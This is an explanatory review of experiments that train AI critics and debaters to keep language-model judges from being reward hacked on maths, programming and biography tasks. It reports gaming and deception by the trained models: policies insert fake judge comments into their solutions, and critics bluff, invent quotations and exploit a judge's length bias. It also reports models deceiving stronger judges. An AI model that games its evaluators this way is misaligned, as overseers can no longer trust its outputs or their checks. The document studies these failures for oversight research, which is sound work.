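*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic against the policy on programming tasks. The critic proposes a test that it expects the policy's program to fail, and an outside checker runs it, so the critic can't earn reward by claiming an error that isn't there. The critic earns 1 if the program fails and 0 if it passes, and the policy earns the opposite. When the researchers froze the critic, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid the errors the critic looked for. A critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The policy's final answers were only slightly better with the trained critic. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the policy solved 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

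When the task was to write short biographies, the policy trained with the frozen critic also learned the bad habit of writing less. The critic picked out a statement that was probably false, and the checker compared it with Wikipedia. The share of true statements rose from 62% to about 82% with either critic. But with the frozen critic, this gain came partly from writing less, and the number of true statements per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8. With the trained critic, that number rose to 21.6.

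These results depended on the checker. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. Debate has no such checker, so the judge has to decide from the text alone whether an objection is sound. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

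An early attempt to train debaters with only a judge had modestly encouraging results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended opposite answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages the debaters quoted. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

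The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the lone persuader quoted less and repeated itself more. The persuader's arguments also transferred poorly to another judge, which suggests that it had learned to exploit the first judge's quirks. But Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals mattered, since verdicts were equally accurate when neither side replied to the other. They also assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

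### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues let the policy write its own answers to problems similar to those in the AIME mathematics contest. They used the known solutions only to measure results, not to train the debaters. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

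The same policy wrote both the solutions and the critiques, with a different prompt for each. It could reason before writing, but the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. Critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the policy lost reward for exceeding the limit. For comparison, the researchers trained one group of policies on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another policy on an exact check of the final answer.

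They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the known answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge approved, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejected. FP is the number of wrong answers it approved, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejected. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

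Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge approves 630 of them along with 90 of the 300 wrong ones. The correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the answers' correctness is 0.61. If the policy then learns to write so convincingly that the judge approves 690 correct answers and 270 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.20, while the judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 72%. The coefficient also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can be used to detect exploitation by either the policy or the critic.

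Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training. The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table gives the peak accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
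| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Exact check of the answer | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge without a critic and the exact check, or about 45%. That percentage is rough because it is a ratio of two small differences and the exact-check figure comes from a single run. If the exact check's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be about 66%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if several answers to the same problem were independent.

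The stability matters more than the two extra points. A developer without known answers could not tell when to stop training, so a policy trained without a critic would probably pass its peak and get worse.

The policy trained without a critic began to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with a critic did not insert such comments, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge kept checking its solutions step by step.

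Tricks like these may generalize easily because they work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps only on some. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the policy trained on exact checks did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was much smaller for a policy trained on the judge's verdicts, because the ways it had learned to win the judge's approval also worked on new problems.

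The comparison is complicated because the answerer learned more slowly in the debate runs. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the answerer. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing, and the baseline runs differed from one another only in their random seeds, so none tested a slower rate. But slower learning alone would not obviously explain debate's higher peak accuracy. The researchers also had earlier and later versions of each player compete, and found that the answerer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. Accuracy therefore levelled off when the players stopped improving, which would be unexpected if slower learning were only delaying the same decline.

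### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer work through most problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters. In some runs, the answerer also gave a rebuttal to the critique before the judge voted.

Without a critic, the policy hacked the weakened judge faster than the original judge. Adding a critic slowed the weakened judge's decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Policy accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest with both a critic and a rebuttal. The policy trained with the weakened judge and both additions was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the original judge and only a critic. Preliminary runs with the original judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal, probably because its verdicts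 already remained reliable without one.

Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the answerer of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The answerer replied in the same style, so the rebuttal's benefit did not come from making the exchange more honest. But a rebuttal does let the answerer point out that a quoted line never appeared in its solution, which even a weak judge can check.

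The researchers also tested whether the reward could overcome instructions to cheat. They prompted the answerer to give a wrong final answer, and it did so early in training, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it stopped following the prompt, because correct solutions won more votes, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This happened with and without a critic, but the judge performed better with one. When the critic was also instructed to mislead and the judge was weak, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

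### Critics that exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. Its critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed, as in the last row of the first table. The paper concludes that, with current models, a critic that hacks the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training.

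The word limit prevented this, but it also restricts honest criticism. A critic with 100 words can point out a sign error but may not have room to explain why a subtle argument fails. At 150 words, the critic wrote more aggressively and occasionally dominated the debate, though the answerer's accuracy did not fall. The right limit probably depends on the judge and the task, and a developer without known answers to check against would have trouble telling whether a limit was working.

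The critic also has the advantage of speaking second, so it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the answerer has to write something that will survive any attack. Some of the resulting objections identified real flaws, such as skipped steps. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, but even a few votes earned the critic some reward. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack.

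Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not regard a lying critic as a failure in itself, because a developer deploys only the answerer and discards the critiques. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they saw little of that ideal in the transcripts, where critiques mixed real objections with capital letters and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In this experiment, the answerer and critic also share weights, so the deployed model has practised bluffing. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that bad behaviour learned in training can spread to unrelated situations, but nobody has yet tested whether that happens here. Separate weights would avoid the problem but double the memory needed.

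Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could recognise errors but had trouble communicating them. They trained it on solutions from a frozen model, this time using the known answers. The critic learned to separate right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when the reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. The second task was also harder than ordinary debate in one respect, because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

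The judge's task also makes persuasion harder. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound. If a critic finds a real mistake in step 3, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out. Debate was meant to spare the judge that work, so it loses some of its advantage.

Simpler designs did no better than the judge alone. Preliminary debates with frozen critics and debates that allowed a draw performed about the same as training without a critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic along with the answerer is essential, but they give few details of these runs. When they showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, the policy hacked the judge faster than before. Asking for short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy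 and led to a steeper decline.

### Two less favourable results

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also with mathematics problems, a weaker judge and a policy that acted as both answerer and critic. The answerer's accuracy rose, and with the weaker of two judges it rose further with a critic than without one. But after about 50 steps, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then criticized it in its last turn, when the answerer could no longer reply.

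This result resembles the third row of the first table, where the answerer still benefits from being correct. It comes from a single random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and a slightly more persuasive critic might have removed the benefit.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also describe misaligned incentives. They used reinforcement learning to train models in prover–estimator debate, a variant that theorists designed to stop debaters from winning with arguments too complex for a judge to assess.

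Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment asked in 2026 whether optimising the critic helps at all. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so they imitated it with best-of-n selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then gave the probability that each solution was correct. To optimise the critic, the researchers picked the critiques that lowered this probability the most. To optimise the answerer, they picked the solutions that held up best under critique. The main test used 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

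On the programming questions, choosing by the judge's score alone led to worse solutions, even as the judge approved more of them. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In all three domains, however, an optimised critic did about as well as an ordinary one.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge gives a correct solution scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 after reading three different critiques, and gives a wrong solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With one random critique of each, the wrong solution scores higher two times out of three. Averaging the scores favours the correct solution, 0.67 to 0.60, and so does taking the lowest score, 0.6 to 0.1. Averaging already picks the correct solution here, so choosing the harshest critique adds nothing. Similarly, in a follow-up by the group, averaging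 over extra critiques helped a lot, but selecting the strongest ones made little further difference except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

Optimisation did help on five of the ten programming questions, where a strong critic could work out a failing case. One of these shows how little the judge may check. A program had to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree. For a centre joined to two other points, the true average is 5, but the program's formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 and found no fault with this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% probability of being correct. Another critique wrongly calculated 4 but correctly declared the formula wrong, and the probability fell to zero. The judge answered with a single word and no reasoning, so it had little chance to notice that 4 was also wrong.

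### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard contest mathematics | Easier contest mathematics | Programming, puzzles, formal proofs |
| Answerer and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class, long private reasoning | Qwen3-30B, at most 768 tokens at a time | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no private reasoning |
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n selection |
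| Effect on answers | Higher peak, no later collapse | More accurate | More accurate in most cases, but an optimised critic adds little |
| Effect on the judge | Stable for most of training | Rejects more correct answers | A critic reduces hacking on programming and proofs |

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Wells and colleagues to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly. A critic that attacks only real errors can win at most 5% of the time when 95% of answers are correct, but up to 35% of the time when 65% are correct. To win more often than that, it has to mislead the judge. The DeepMind policy started near 65% correct, so its critic had more real errors to learn from.

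Wells and colleagues made their task harder by limiting the length of the model's reasoning, but the limit also applied to the critic. Finding an error in a long calculation takes more reasoning than calling the solution inadequate. The DeepMind critic could reason privately at length, and only the critique it showed the judge had to be short. Combining long private reasoning with a short critique may favour real objections over rhetoric, although nobody has varied the limits on reasoning and critique length separately.

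The two teams' findings are also more similar than they appear. DeepMind's critic exploited the judge too until the researchers limited its words. Without those limits, DeepMind might have reported worse results than Wells and colleagues did.

The disagreement with Arcadia Alignment concerns whether the critic needs training. The group used best-of-n selection with at most 20 answers, a KL divergence of about 2, which is much less optimisation than reinforcement learning can apply. A critic that has not been trained against the policy may handle ordinary answers well but fail once the policy learns something new, such as posing as the judge in nearly every solution. The frozen critic in *RLAC* became less effective in this way. Selection also treats each question separately, so it gives no extra weight to a trick that works on all of them. Arcadia Alignment lists this among the limits of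 its method, and adds that its questions may have been too easy, or its optimisation too weak, for a trained critic to make a difference.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims, as in the successful debates that Elasky and colleagues ran with untrained critics. Checking probably matters even more with a trained critic, because training rewards the critic for any claim the judge accepts unchecked.

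These teams trained or tested only on tasks with exact answers, which they needed to measure hacking. Developers would want debate mainly for tasks without such answers, such as open-ended research or long documents, where the judge has less to check a critic's claims against. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying these tasks by replacing the known answers with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a policy learned to deceive a stronger judge it had never trained against, so high scores from such a judge would not be enough to show that debate had worked.
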